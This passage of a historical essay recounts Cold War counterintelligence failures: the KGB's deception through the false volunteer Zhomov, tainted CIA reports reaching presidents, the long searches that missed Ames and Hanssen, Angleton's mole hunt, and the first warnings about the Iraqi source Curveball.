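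The KGB used other false sources to explain the arrests. In 1986 an anonymous writer who claimed to be a KGB officer sent six letters to a CIA officer in Bonn, saying that a technical penetration of the CIA's Moscow station had exposed a source the agency had recently lost. The CIA later concluded that no such officer existed. In May 1987 the KGB sent Aleksandr Zhomov, the false volunteer. Orleans reconstructed his case from published accounts because the primary documents remain classified.

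Zhomov was convincing because he was a KGB staff officer, who supervised the teams following CIA officers around Moscow. In 1971 a CIA officer, Burton Gerber, had studied volunteers whom Angleton's staff had condemned as plants, and found no case in which the KGB had used one of its own staff officers as bait, apparently because such a man could do great harm if he really defected. Many of Gerber's colleagues came to treat this finding as a rule. Orleans thinks Ames probably told the KGB about it, though no available document proves that he did.

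Zhomov approached Jack Downing, the CIA's Moscow station chief, in the last carriage of the night train to Leningrad. The papers he passed included recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. In June he warned that the KGB would soon send a series of false volunteers to keep the station busy. The KGB then sent them, which made him look reliable. The CIA feared that turning the volunteers away would expose him, so the station spent most of its time running sources it knew to be false.

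Also in June, Zhomov supplied an accurate list of the CIA sources the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986. He attributed every loss to excellent Soviet surveillance and careless work by the CIA and its agents, which would have meant the agency had no need to look for a mole.

The CIA could not question Zhomov properly. He had dictated the arrangement, in which Downing left his car unlocked outside a restaurant or cinema on Friday nights and Zhomov put papers in the briefcase inside. Counterintelligence officers wanted to send him harder questions, but some managers worried that this would annoy him. By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were taking informal votes after each exchange, and a majority judged him genuine in only about half of them. That July the CIA arranged to smuggle him to Helsinki, but he never turned up.

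Orleans finds no evidence that Zhomov persuaded the CIA to prefer his story to the possibility of a mole. Gerber, by then head of the Soviet division, and his deputy, Redmond, had accepted him knowing that he might be false. They reasoned that even his lies would indicate what the KGB wanted to hide. He may still have delayed the CIA's focus on Ames, which did not begin until November 1989. His reporting also seems to have led the agency to discard information from Sergey Fedorenko, a genuine Russian volunteer, because he might be under KGB control. Ames was one of the few officers who disagreed. The KGB had apparently not told Ames about Zhomov, since Ames warned his handlers in 1990 that the CIA had this source in Moscow.

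### Why the reports went out without warnings

Only a few people at headquarters knew Zhomov's story. Information from other controlled sources, much of it about weapons, reached the Pentagon and the White House through the Soviet division's reports officers. These officers turned what a source had provided into reports for the rest of the government and decided how to describe him. Analysts depended on that description because they usually could not judge the source themselves.

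Risen explained that CIA rules allowed officers to circulate information from a controlled source if the report clearly identified it as such. This was reasonable because such information is often true, and even a lie can be informative to a reader who knows its source. But many of these reports lacked an adequate warning. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Activities* (1997), the CIA had suspected some sources as early as 1986, yet the Directorate of Operations either failed to inform readers or misinformed them. The agency also appeared to have done little to find out whether the information was true.

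The officers involved seem to have had several reasons for not warning readers. The Soviet division's former head of reports and some of his colleagues reportedly believed that much of the material was genuine and that a warning would distract from it. Senator Arlen Specter, chairman of the Senate committee, said that mid-level officers thought they had screened out the disinformation. They may have caught some of it, but the CIA had just lost many of the people who could have told it which Soviet military claims were false.

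Pentagon staff who developed and bought weapons also kept asking for raw Soviet military intelligence as quickly as possible. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, later said that the division still needed sources and had to produce reports. According to the Michigan Daily, Specter said that one officer had passed along tainted reports 16 times. But the head of reports was not solely responsible, since his successors kept leaving out the warnings after he was removed.

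Thomas Powers, a historian of the CIA, suspected a cover-up. He argued in *Of Knowing and Not Knowing* that the agency kept sending reports to hide the loss of its best agents from the president, because the White House would have asked why if the reports had stopped. He added that experienced officers know the other side is in control when agents suddenly disappear. Powers conceded that investigators had no proof that would stand up in court. The three former directors concerned, William Webster, Robert Gates and James Woolsey, told Deutch that nobody had told them suspect material was going to the White House. Ambition, demand from the Pentagon and misplaced confidence could have produced the same reports without any plan to deceive the president.

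Accounts differed on who had been warned. Some CIA officials maintained that they had properly identified the doubtful sources. Specter said that the versions of the reports sent to other agencies had indicated the questionable origins, but that the presidents had not been told.

### What the damage assessment counted

A team of analysts and operations officers spent about a year and a half on the damage assessment. The CIA memorandum *Meeting on Support to the Ames Damage Assessment* (January 1995) describes how the team asked the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services to list highly sensitive reports from January 1985 to February 1994 that had had a major impact on programmes, policies or military doctrine. The team then planned to check the case files for signs that a source's information had changed after Ames betrayed him. Someone at the meeting noted that reports were sometimes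 hard to recognise by title.

The team sorted the sources by whether Ames had betrayed them. It treated reports as suspect if they came from agents Ames admitted betraying but who kept reporting. It generally accepted reports from agents Moscow had apparently never discovered. The hardest arguments were about agents Ames might have betrayed or helped the KGB identify.

The team identified about 900 reports for review and found that 95 had gone out without proper warning. Of these, 35 came from sources the CIA believed Moscow controlled and 60 from sources it had suspicions about. That is roughly one in ten, but it is not an error rate for the CIA's reporting on the Soviet Union, partly because readers had been asked to pick out important reports. The 95 may also have contained much accurate information. Specter and the committee's vice-chairman, Bob Kerrey, complained that the team had not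 examined every report from suspect sources.

In November 1995 Specter said that 11 of the 35 reports from controlled sources had gone to presidents. He said that Ronald Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton had all received tainted material, and that Clinton had received at least one report before his inauguration. In December Deutch said that at least three of the 95 reports were used in reporting to the president, two from suspected sources and one from a source believed to be controlled.

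Deutch's words "at least" allow for a higher total, but the two accounts still conflict. Specter cited eleven reports from sources believed to be controlled, while Deutch cited one. They may have counted different things, perhaps reports delivered to a president versus reports used in his regular briefings. The Senate committee's 1997 account named Bush and Clinton among the recipients and gave no number. The public evidence establishes that some tainted material reached presidents without adequate warning, but not how much.

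### The effect on weapons and arms control

When the story broke, Specter said the controlled sources had given the United States an inflated view of Soviet military power and might have led it to spend billions of dollars on unnecessary weapons. Members of Congress pointed to the F-22 fighter as a possible example. Another concern was a report that a new Soviet anti-aircraft missile had an additional capability. That report had allegedly prompted expensive work on American aircraft radar.

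The reviews that followed did not support the larger figure. A Pentagon panel under the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency found that tainted intelligence had not "in and of itself" shaped any policy or weapons purchase. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 1997 that preliminary studies by the Defense and State departments had found that the tainted reports played no significant role in policy, doctrine or budgets. Deutch said that the effect on weapons programmes ranged from negligible to measurable "only on the margin". Specter later quoted a defence official who put the cost of speeding up some purchases at about $200 million, far short of billions.

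The Pentagon was judging its own decisions, and the panel's test was lenient. The government rarely buys a fighter because of one report, so a report could have contributed to a bad decision without deciding it "in and of itself". Specter was running for president and had made his claim before the studies were done. The evidence is against billions in waste, but it does not rule out smaller effects across many decisions.

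The effect on what people believed seems to have been greater. Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996) reports that tainted information influenced the CIA and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian military capability, and that Deutch told Congress it had played “a substantial role in shaping the debate”. The damage assessment found, for example, that controlled sources had influenced a study of America's general purpose forces in the late 1980s and analyses that altered plans for logistics and bases. It also found that their reporting may have exaggerated Soviet and Russian research on cruise missiles and fighters.

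Ames was not the only reason Americans overestimated Soviet strength. Government Executive notes that intelligence agencies had reported in the late 1970s that the Soviet economy was deteriorating, and that these findings were unwelcome in the 1980s, when defence spending was rising. A false report of a new weapon would have found a receptive audience in those years, whoever sent it.

Deutch concluded that Moscow wanted to convince the United States that it was still a superpower with strong military research. Powers doubted that the exaggeration served Soviet interests, because the American military build-up had helped bankrupt the Soviet Union. He speculated that the KGB might have been undermining Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to slow the arms race.

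The finding on arms control was more reassuring. Ames had given Moscow American intelligence papers prepared for negotiations on nuclear weapons and on conventional forces in Europe. But Deutch said the damage assessment found no major instance in which Soviet negotiators had manoeuvred the United States or NATO into giving up a military capability or accepting terms for checking compliance that they would otherwise have refused.

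The missing information may have mattered more than the false reports. According to Risen, Deutch said that the loss of agents made it harder to understand Gorbachev's relationship with Communist hard-liners, and later to predict Boris Yeltsin's policy on nuclear proliferation and the former Soviet republics. It also hid how far Russian military technology had declined. Ames's betrayal let the KGB remove people who might have reported that decline and use sources it controlled to describe continued strength. Analysts still had satellites and other intelligence, but they had fewer human sources to contradict the false ones.

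### What Ames caused and what CIA managers chose

Ames betrayed the agents and gave the KGB much of its knowledge of how to deceive the CIA. The Soviet authorities chose to execute agents and to run a deception. Ames did not decide how the CIA's Soviet division labelled its reports. He left headquarters work for language training in October 1985 and moved the following July to Rome, where he continued spying. Colleagues in Washington sent out the reports while he was away.

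If those colleagues had put clear warnings on all 95 reports, the agents would still have died, and Washington would still have known less about Soviet politics and weapons. But readers could have discounted the doubtful claims or asked why Moscow wanted them believed. The CIA could have added the warnings without knowing it had a mole, because its officers already doubted the sources. The KGB had also been sending false volunteers before Ames approached it, and his first note was about some of them. Poor labelling could therefore have misled policymakers even if he had never spied.

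Managers had neglected the CIA's counterintelligence office, which should have pressed these doubts. Deutch said it was poorly staffed and organised, and that infighting had damaged its coordination with the Justice Department. Frederick Hitz, the agency's inspector general, recommended holding 12 officers responsible for the tainted reports, including the three former directors. Eleven of the 12 had retired. Deutch reprimanded the one still employed, barred two from working for the agency again, and reprimanded or warned four more. He took no action against the other five and declined to hold the former directors accountable.

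Kerrey objected that the directors should have known. They answered that Hitz himself had failed to highlight the problem in a 1991 report on the Soviet division, and said they had never seen that report. A CIA spokesman confirmed that Webster's office had received it.

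## Robert Hanssen and the failed searches for moles

In June 1985 Ames told the KGB that two of its officers, Sergei Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, were working for the FBI. In October Robert Hanssen, an FBI supervisor, anonymously volunteered to spy for the KGB and gave it the same two names. The Soviet authorities executed both officers. Because Ames and Hanssen had each betrayed them, American investigators who found one could overlook the other. The FBI arrested Ames in 1994 and Hanssen in 2001.

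Neither man was unusually skilful at hiding what he did. Both left evidence that investigators could have found years earlier, but their jobs brought them close to the people searching for moles.

### Hanssen's three periods of spying

Hanssen trained as an accountant and served in the Chicago police before he joined the FBI in 1976. His colleagues knew him as a dour loner with unusual computer skills who attended mass every day, had six children and held strongly anti-communist views. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General interviewed him extensively for *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003), the fullest public account of his case.

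Hanssen showed little aptitude for running operations and managed people badly, but he kept finding jobs in which he could read other people's secrets. Before he joined a counterintelligence squad in New York, he spent hours in an unmonitored file room and worked out who some of the FBI's most important Soviet sources were. In the early 1980s he helped justify the FBI's budget to Congress, work that gave him access to sensitive information from every part of the Bureau's Intelligence Division. He then moved to the Soviet Analytical Unit, where he could read about the most sensitive sources and technical operations against Moscow.

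| Period | Buyer | Hanssen's work at the time | Main losses | Known payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 to spring 1981 | GRU, Soviet military intelligence | Counterintelligence in New York, including its database | The identity of a long-serving FBI source in the GRU | At least $21,000 |
| October 1985 to December 1991 | KGB | Surveillance squad in New York, then the Soviet Analytical Unit and other headquarters posts | Motorin, Martynov and other sources; American strategy for nuclear war; weapons technology; the locations of KGB defectors | At least $500,000 and three diamonds |
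| July 1999 to February 2001 | Russian intelligence | Liaison post at the State Department | Names of people under investigation for espionage; two FBI sources in Russian intelligence; two technical operations | $50,000, and another $50,000 that the FBI found first |

Hanssen first stopped spying because his wife caught him reading a GRU message in the basement. He said that he confessed to a priest, who suggested giving the money to charity. He attributed the second break to guilt, but the inspectors were sceptical because the Soviet Union was collapsing and he knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for moles.

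In 1993 Hanssen approached a GRU officer in a garage and introduced himself as an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB. The officer refused his package, and Russia protested to Washington, apparently thinking that the FBI had staged the approach. The FBI opened an investigation, which Hanssen followed on the FBI's computers.

Hanssen called himself "Ramon Garcia" and never told the KGB his real name, so a KGB officer who defected could not reveal it. He also gave the KGB an FBI analysis of possible Soviet moles, from which his handlers could have learned how the FBI was thinking about people like him.

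### The first task forces

By the end of 1985 the CIA's Soviet division knew that Edward Lee Howard alone could not explain its losses. The CIA tested whether the KGB was reading its messages and limited knowledge of new cases to a few people. But according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, it did not set up a team to explain the losses until October 1986. The team had four members, two of them retired officers. Managers kept it small to reduce the chance that a mole would hear about it. The team looked for features the lost cases shared, but drew up no formal list of suspects and did not fully compare the lost cases with those that had survived.

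The FBI learned of the arrests of Motorin and Martynov at about the same time and assigned six agents to find the cause. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), the agents tried to list every FBI employee who had known about the two men. They found as many as 250 likely names in the Washington Field Office alone. They investigated none of these employees and looked mainly at possible explanations at the CIA, about which they knew very little.

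In September 1987 the agents reported that they had found no evidence of a current mole in the FBI, but they did not mention that they had hardly looked for one. The FBI's poor control of its secrets had helped Hanssen in two ways. He could learn about cases he had no reason to know about, and so many colleagues could do the same that the list of suspects was too long to use.

A second FBI study, in November 1988, examined more than 50 operations that had gone wrong since 1986 and suggested that the most likely explanation was a mole in the CIA. In its 1997 report on Ames, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General cited what appears to be the same study as a clue the FBI should have pursued. The office's 2003 report on Hanssen found that he had betrayed most of the significant operations in the study. Once investigators had caught Ames, they could easily mistake evidence about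 Hanssen for more evidence about Ames.

Meanwhile, the CIA's team kept having to stop its search. In early 1987 a Marine guard told investigators that another guard, Clayton Lonetree, had let the KGB into the American embassy in Moscow. This could have explained all the losses, and the team spent months on the claim before concluding that it was false. Ames, who was then in Rome, wrote to the KGB that the Lonetree case would draw attention away from him. In 1988 the CIA created a Counterintelligence Center, and setting it up took much of the team's time. One investigator was left to work on the losses, and he had other cases too.

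Senior managers in the Soviet division did not demand faster progress because they knew they were suspects themselves and did not want to seem to be influencing the search. The CIA Inspector General did not accept this reason, since a senior colleague who was not a suspect could have taken charge.

Ames tried to move closer to the search. Soon after returning from Rome in 1989, he offered to set up a group to review all the CIA's Soviet cases for signs of counterintelligence problems. In October 1990 he joined the Counterintelligence Center, which was responsible for finding the mole. Its managers knew that colleagues had doubts about him, but they needed an operations officer and thought the risk was manageable. The post gave him access to data on American double agents.

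### Ames's money

In November 1989 a colleague who knew the Ameses well provided the first information that pointed directly at Ames, reporting that the couple had gone to Rome with little money and come back rich. The colleague also knew that Ames had had access to the lost cases and that his wife's family was not wealthy. An investigator soon found that Ames had bought a house for $540,000 with no recorded mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury reported three large cash transactions, worth about $50,000 in all.

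The investigator then left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over the case. When he came back, his managers sent him abroad to follow other leads. In December 1990 he asked the CIA's Office of Security to reinvestigate Ames, but his memorandum also suggested innocent sources for the money, such as an insurance policy or the wife's family.

Ames had been telling colleagues for years that his wife was rich. The story was more plausible because the investigator on his case had recently spent a year examining another officer in the Soviet division who lived far beyond his salary, and had found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that Ames's in-laws were prominent and had once donated land worth millions of dollars. This seemed to confirm Ames's story, though it contradicted the colleague who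 had reported him.

The search improved in 1991, when two FBI employees and two CIA officers formed a joint team. They identified 198 CIA employees who had known about the lost cases and chose 29 to examine more closely, partly on evidence and partly on what one account called "some kind of vibes". When the team interviewed Ames that November, he twice volunteered that he had once left a safe containing case histories unlocked. He was probably offering an innocent explanation for the losses, but the admission seems to have made the interviewers more suspicious.

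In 1992 the team finally obtained Ames's bank and credit card records, which showed that he and his wife were charging as much as $30,000 a month. In August a CIA officer compared the dates of his bank deposits with the dates of his authorised lunches with the Soviet diplomat Sergey Chuvakhin. Ames had often deposited large sums on the business day after a lunch. He had stopped filing proper reports on the lunches, but the FBI's Washington office had its own record of many of them.

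Investigators needed neither a defector nor new technology to make this comparison. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that they could have obtained the records in 1987 or 1988, and that only about 40 CIA employees had known about all the lost cases. The CIA Inspector General blamed the stalled financial inquiry for a delay of at least two years.

Even then, no one on the team asked the FBI to open an investigation. They waited for their final report, which came out in March 1993 and listed Ames as one of 40 people with access. By then, most of the FBI squad that was supposed to pursue suspects had gone back to other work. That September, a new squad searched Ames's rubbish and found a note to his Russian handlers.

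### What the polygraphs missed

A polygraph, or lie detector, records bodily reactions such as breathing and pulse while someone answers questions. The examiner has to decide whether a reaction comes from deception or something else, such as nervousness.

In May 1986, Ames took his first polygraph test since he had begun spying. His response suggested deception when the examiner asked whether a foreign service had tried to recruit him. He explained that his work involved recruiting Soviets, and that he worried they might approach him in Rome. The examiner asked again, decided he was now truthful, and described him as “bright [and] direct”. FBI specialists who studied the charts in 1993 thought the original reaction had never been resolved. They also saw signs of deception in his responses to questions about disclosing secrets.

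In April 1991, when the CIA already suspected Ames, its Office of Security finished a thorough background investigation of him. It sent the results forward on the day of his next polygraph test, but the examiner did not see them. The investigators also wanted the test to seem routine, so nobody asked about his house or his cash. Ames reacted to a question about contacts with foreigners, and the examiner ended the session without a result. Four days later a different examiner passed him. The first examiner noted that he was “not 100% convinced because of the money situation”.

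Some CIA polygraphers later argued that Ames's charts were worthless because the examiners had been too friendly, so he had less fear of detection and less reason to react. The KGB had given him no special training, only advice to relax. The CIA's use of the result was a more serious failure, because passing the 1991 test made investigators less suspicious even though it had not covered the facts that worried them.

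Hanssen never took a polygraph during his 25 years at the FBI. After Ames's arrest, FBI counterintelligence managers asked for random tests, but the most senior managers refused, mainly because they feared false positives. This was a reasonable concern. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees, two of whom are moles, and a test catches both moles but wrongly flags one honest employee in twenty. The test would flag about 500 innocent employees along with the two moles.

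Polygraphs may still deter people. Ames said he might not have started spying in 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. Howard had already lost his job because of a polygraph. Hanssen told the inspectors that a detailed financial disclosure form would have deterred him most. He had deposited KGB cash in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. But a form would have helped only if someone had checked the answers. Ames had prepared a notarised letter saying his mother-in-law had given him the house, and nobody asked to see it.

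### The wrong man at the CIA

Ames's spying could not explain everything the Americans had lost. Earley, a journalist, notes that before Ames began spying, someone had exposed Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU general who worked for the Americans. Someone had also warned Felix Bloch, a State Department official under investigation for espionage. Hanssen had told the Soviets about both Polyakov and the Bloch investigation, but the FBI decided early that the second mole worked for the CIA.

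The FBI suspected Brian Kelley. According to The Washington Times (2011), Kelley had worked out how Moscow communicated with its agents under deep cover, which led to the discovery of Bloch. When the Bloch case leaked, Kelley's knowledge of it helped make him the suspect. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General thought it understandable that the FBI began with him, given what the FBI knew at the time.

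The inspectors were much more critical of what followed. A long investigation produced no conclusive evidence, but the squad became more certain of the suspect's guilt, partly because it believed it had chosen him by an objective and scientific process. Several senior managers had serious doubts, but they deferred to the squad and let it send the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated his guilt as settled. The FBI left out the weaknesses and setbacks in its case, so the department's lawyers could not judge it properly. CIA officers might have objected, but they were not equal partners in the search.

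CBS News' *To Catch A Spy* reports that the investigation lasted four years and nearly destroyed Kelley's life and career. The Bend Bulletin's *Brian Kelley, 68, U.S. agent accused of being KGB spy* (2011) reports that investigators followed him, interrogated him, and told him he might face a capital charge. His employer suspended him. Another former CIA officer, writing for ClearanceJobs, describes being one of several wrongly suspected officers who spent years on leave or doing unclassified work before the FBI cleared them.

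Throughout the search, the FBI did not open even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees, although it had information that the mole might be one of them. The bureau had looked for a mole in its own ranks before. Smithsonian Magazine's *When the FBI Spent Decades Hunting for a Soviet Spy* describes a search, prompted in 1962 by a Soviet source who said there was a mole in the bureau, that cast a shadow over hundreds of agents' careers across three decades. By the time of the search for Hanssen, the inspectors found, the FBI was reluctant to investigate its own employees unless a lead pointed to a particular one.

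The FBI had received a lead about Hanssen in 1990. His brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed the report. The two men later disagreed about what Wauck had said, but the inspectors believed it was enough to require follow-up. The FBI had no standard procedure for passing on such a report and no central office to receive it.

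### Hanssen's searches for his own name

In 1995 the FBI sent Hanssen to the State Department, largely because he had proved unable to supervise people. The work took a few hours a day, and nobody checked whether he was there. The FBI gave him a computer connected to its Automated Case Support system, which held records of its investigations. He could read thousands of classified documents that had nothing to do with his job.

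Hanssen regularly searched the system for his own name and home address, and for the places where he and the Russians left packages. If a search found nothing, he had some assurance that the FBI was not investigating him. In the spring of 1999 he came across the FBI's most important search for a Russian mole, because staff had uploaded many of the investigation's documents by mistake. The mole was Hanssen, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day.

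Hanssen decided to save the CIA officer by warning Moscow. He had not spied successfully for more than seven years, and the inspectors concluded that what he had discovered about the search for the mole, together with his debts, led him to start again.

Kelley apparently came to believe that Hanssen had framed him. *Spies, Truth, And Forgiveness*, an article in The Wanderer by someone who knew Kelley, repeats the claim. Hanssen benefited from the FBI's mistake, but the inspectors' chronology indicates that he didn't cause it, since the FBI had already settled on a CIA suspect when he found the file.

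The system recorded its users' searches, as Justice Department rules required, but the FBI reviewed the records only after someone had alleged wrongdoing. The inspectors traced this practice to a security programme that relied on employees' loyalty. Nobody had made an allegation against Hanssen, so the FBI did not review his searches, which could have supported one. His repeated searches for his own name and address, along with thousands of others unrelated to his job, would have been much harder to explain than looking himself up once, as many employees may have done, although an auditor would not have recognised the hiding places he searched for.

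Hanssen was good at explaining away suspicious behaviour. In the early 1990s he broke into the computers of colleagues who worked on Soviet counterintelligence. He grew nervous and told his managers, presenting the break-in as a warning about poor security, and nobody questioned him. When technicians later found that he had tried to install a password-breaking program, he said he had needed it to connect a colour printer. His managers accepted the explanation, and the incident never reached his security file.

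### The evidence that exposed them

In late 2000 the FBI obtained the information that identified Hanssen. The public summary of the official inquiry does not describe that information. The Wanderer, a weaker source, says the FBI paid a defector for a recording of the unidentified spy talking to his Soviet handler. If so, Hanssen's false name could not protect him, because colleagues might recognize his voice. The FBI brought him back to headquarters, where it could watch him more easily, by offering him a senior job in computer security. In February 2001 agents arrested him after he left a package for the Russians.

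The decisive evidence against Hanssen, Ames and Philby was in each case something the mole could not alter or suppress. For Hanssen, it came from Moscow. For Ames, it was his bank records and what a colleague knew about his wife's family. For Philby, it was Flora Solomon's memory of a conversation in the 1930s.

But such evidence could also come from inside the organisation. The FBI held the records of Hanssen's searches, but he did not have to explain them because no one was reading them. In Ames's case, investigators needed both outside and internal evidence to identify him. His bank records showed unexplained money, and the CIA's files showed that he was one of about 40 people with access to the lost cases.

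The agencies also did not always act promptly on the independent evidence they had. The tip about Ames came more than four years before his arrest, and Wauck's warning more than ten years before Hanssen's. There may be other moles against whom no such evidence appeared. The Intercept (2022) reports that investigators in the 1990s began looking for a "fourth man", thought to be a CIA officer, but have never arrested or charged anyone.

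### Angleton and the cost of suspicion

The CIA had earlier made the opposite mistake under James Angleton, who ran its counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974. He believed that the KGB had moles high in the agency and controlled nearly all the Soviets who offered to help it. Royden's CIA article *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (2011), based mostly on classified internal studies, traces how this belief developed.

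Angleton's suspicion of moles began with real deceptions. In London during the Second World War, he learned how Britain had taken control of German spies and used them to mislead Germany. The British could tell whether the Germans believed the false reports because they were reading German messages. Angleton reasoned that a KGB deception would need similar feedback, which moles inside the CIA could provide. In 1952 the CIA learned that a Polish resistance movement it supported was controlled by communist intelligence. Then Angleton's friend Philby turned out to be a Soviet agent. Royden thinks this betrayal almost certainly affected Angleton deeply, although there is no record of his reaction to Philby's flight.

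Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer who defected in December 1961, gave Angleton a theory that supported his fears. At first Golitsyn knew of only one KGB agent connected with the CIA, a man called "Sasha" who had worked in Germany. He ruled out an agent as senior as the head of a country desk. By October 1964 he was naming five CIA employees as moles and suggesting that there might be thirty. The CIA gave him their files so he could look for more evidence. He also maintained that the hostility between China and the Soviet Union was staged.

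Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, contradicted much of this. He had contacted the CIA in 1962 and defected in January 1964. He said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. If Nosenko was lying, the Soviet Union might have been involved in the assassination. Golitsyn said Nosenko was a plant, and Angleton agreed.

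In April 1964 the CIA gave Nosenko his first polygraph. The examiner later said his superiors had told him beforehand that Nosenko was a plant and that he should break Nosenko's story. He accused Nosenko of deception in all his answers, but later reviewers found no deception on several important questions. Ames's examiners, who had expected an honest colleague, passed him. In both cases the result seems to have depended heavily on what the examiner already believed.

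The CIA kept Nosenko in isolation and interrogated him for more than three years. He had lied about some things, including his rank, which made it easier to doubt the rest of his account. In 1965 Leonard McCoy, an officer in the Soviet division, wrote a 31-page defence of him, but the head of the division rejected it. The CIA's Office of Security took over the case in 1967 and cleared him the next year. He had provided information on about 2,000 KGB officers and 300 of their agents or contacts.

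Angleton never accepted this. Under the theory, the KGB had sent Nosenko to discredit Golitsyn, and any later source who vouched for Nosenko must also be a plant. Testimony in Nosenko's favour therefore could not count as evidence against the theory.

The search inside the CIA ruined careers. Peter Karlow had to resign in 1963, even though an FBI investigation had concluded that he was not "Sasha". Angleton's accusations stalled Richard Kovich's career, though nobody ever found evidence against him. Congress later compensated Karlow and Kovich's family. David Murphy, who ran the Soviet division and had supported the theory about Nosenko, became a suspect himself. Angleton's own staff cleared Murphy in 1970, but Angleton continued to distrust him. The FBI agreed with Golitsyn about only one of the five people he named, Igor Orlov, who had stopped working for the CIA in 1961.

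Royden repeats the charge that Angleton paralysed operations against the Soviet Union. Tennent Bagley, one of Nosenko's first CIA contacts, denied it at a 2012 conference. In the proceedings, *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014), he argues that the CIA turned away no defectors because of Angleton, and that each investigation of an employee followed a specific lead. In his view, critics called Angleton paranoid to discredit a sceptic who disagreed with them.

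Bagley also said that at least two moles had worked inside the CIA in Angleton's time, and that circumstantial evidence pointed to two more. He thought later officers had overcorrected by accepting sources too easily, and all the CIA's sources in Cuba turned out to be under Cuban control.

Bagley was Angleton's friend and had staked much of his reputation on Nosenko's guilt. Royden's sources may also be biased, because CIA officers wrote the main studies after the agency had forced Angleton out. Polyakov's case suggests that Bagley was partly right about paralysis. Angleton considered Polyakov a plant, but the CIA kept running him for years and received excellent intelligence. The Soviets later executed him, which is strong evidence that he was genuine.

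Bagley's argument about moles is a weaker defense of Angleton. It shows that he was right to look for them, but by Bagley's own account, at least two came to light only after the Cold War, so Angleton's search had harmed innocent officers without catching those moles.

The agency's reaction against Angleton also affected the search for Ames. In 1994, the CIA Inspector General found that officials were still using the "Angleton Syndrome" as an excuse for giving counterintelligence too little weight. In 1986, when Ames was already spying, a presidential advisory board examined how the CIA had missed the warning signs about Howard. The board partly blamed the Soviet division, whose head Angleton had suspected two decades earlier, for being unable to "think the unthinkable", that one of the CIA's own operations officers could be a spy.

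## How Curveball's false reports shaped the estimate on Iraq

Curveball, the one outsider among the four cases, is an Iraqi named Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi. He arrived in Munich seeking asylum in November 1999 and told German intelligence officers that Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons (Prados, *The Record on Curveball*, 2007). Just over three years later, the American secretary of state described these factories, which did not exist, to the United Nations.

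American agencies already had reason to fear they were missing something in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent, but in the mid-1990s Iraq admitted to making about 30,000 litres and loading some of it into bombs and missile warheads. Analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding weapons and that they had been too slow to suspect it. After UN inspectors left in 1998, the agencies had little new information. In a 1999 estimate they judged that Iraq was “probably continuing work to develop and produce” biological agents, according to the WMD Commission. This judgment was also wrong, but they had presented it as a probability.

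### From Munich to the Defense Intelligence Agency

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, questioned Janabi nearly twice a week for a year and a half, by his own account. According to the blog Musings on Iraq (2011), he told the BND that he had supervised construction work on mobile laboratories at a warehouse called Djerf al-Nadaf, that Iraq had built seven of these laboratories from 1997, and that he had seen a fatal accident in 1998.

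The BND should have checked whether Janabi had held that job and been in Iraq at the time. His employer had fired him in 1995. The Germans found some of the flaws in his story in 2000. Janabi later said that he retracted his story when they confronted him with his former boss's denials, but that the BND still took him seriously, DefenceTalk reports. He had an obvious interest in sharing the blame, so his account of the BND's reaction calls for some caution.

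The BND passed on what Curveball said but would not let the Americans question him, telling them that he refused to speak to Americans and did not know English. In fact, he spoke to the Germans in a mixture of English and Arabic, which they translated into German. Officers of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) then translated the German into English, so analysts in Washington could not easily tell his own words from a translator's.

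After the war, accounts differed even on what Curveball had claimed. Five senior BND officials told Drogin and Goetz, writing for the Los Angeles Times, that he had never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. In the version that reached American analysts, he had been present at a production run when an accident killed 12 workers. The BND officials were defending their own service, but the Americans had no recording or transcript to settle the matter.

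The Defense HUMINT Service, the DIA's branch for human sources, should have validated Curveball next. Between January 2000 and September 2001 it distributed almost 100 of his reports without trying to find out whether he was truthful. Its officials told the Commission that the service was just a "conduit". In their view, a source was validated if analysts found the information credible.

Analysts could not tell from his reports alone whether he had ever held the job he described. The Commission accepted that it is hard to vet someone whom another country controls, but pointed out that the CIA routinely tries to do so.

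In February 2003, CIA officers raised concerns that nobody had vetted Curveball. A division chief at the Defense HUMINT Service wrote to a subordinate that he was “shocked” by the suggestion that the source might be unreliable. The subordinate replied that the CIA was “up to their old tricks” and accidentally sent the reply to the CIA as well.

### How CIA analysts explained the warnings

At the CIA, Curveball's reports went to a weapons analysis centre known as WINPAC. In early 2000, its analysts compared his story with older intelligence and satellite pictures. They found it plausible, partly because it was so technically detailed and would explain why inspectors had found nothing. Specialists already believed that biological weapons programmes around the world were moving towards smaller, mobile facilities. This belief, which one State Department analyst later said had worked like a built-in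 bias, was part of the circular validation that Butler described.

The first warnings concerned Curveball's behaviour. In May 2000 a Defense Department official on loan to the CIA, the only American intelligence officer to meet him before the war, looked for signs that he had been near a biological accident. The medical result was inconclusive, but Curveball seemed to have a bad hangover. He also spoke excellent English, so one of the BND's reasons for keeping the Americans away was untrue. By early 2001 the BND was describing him as “out of control” and could not find him.

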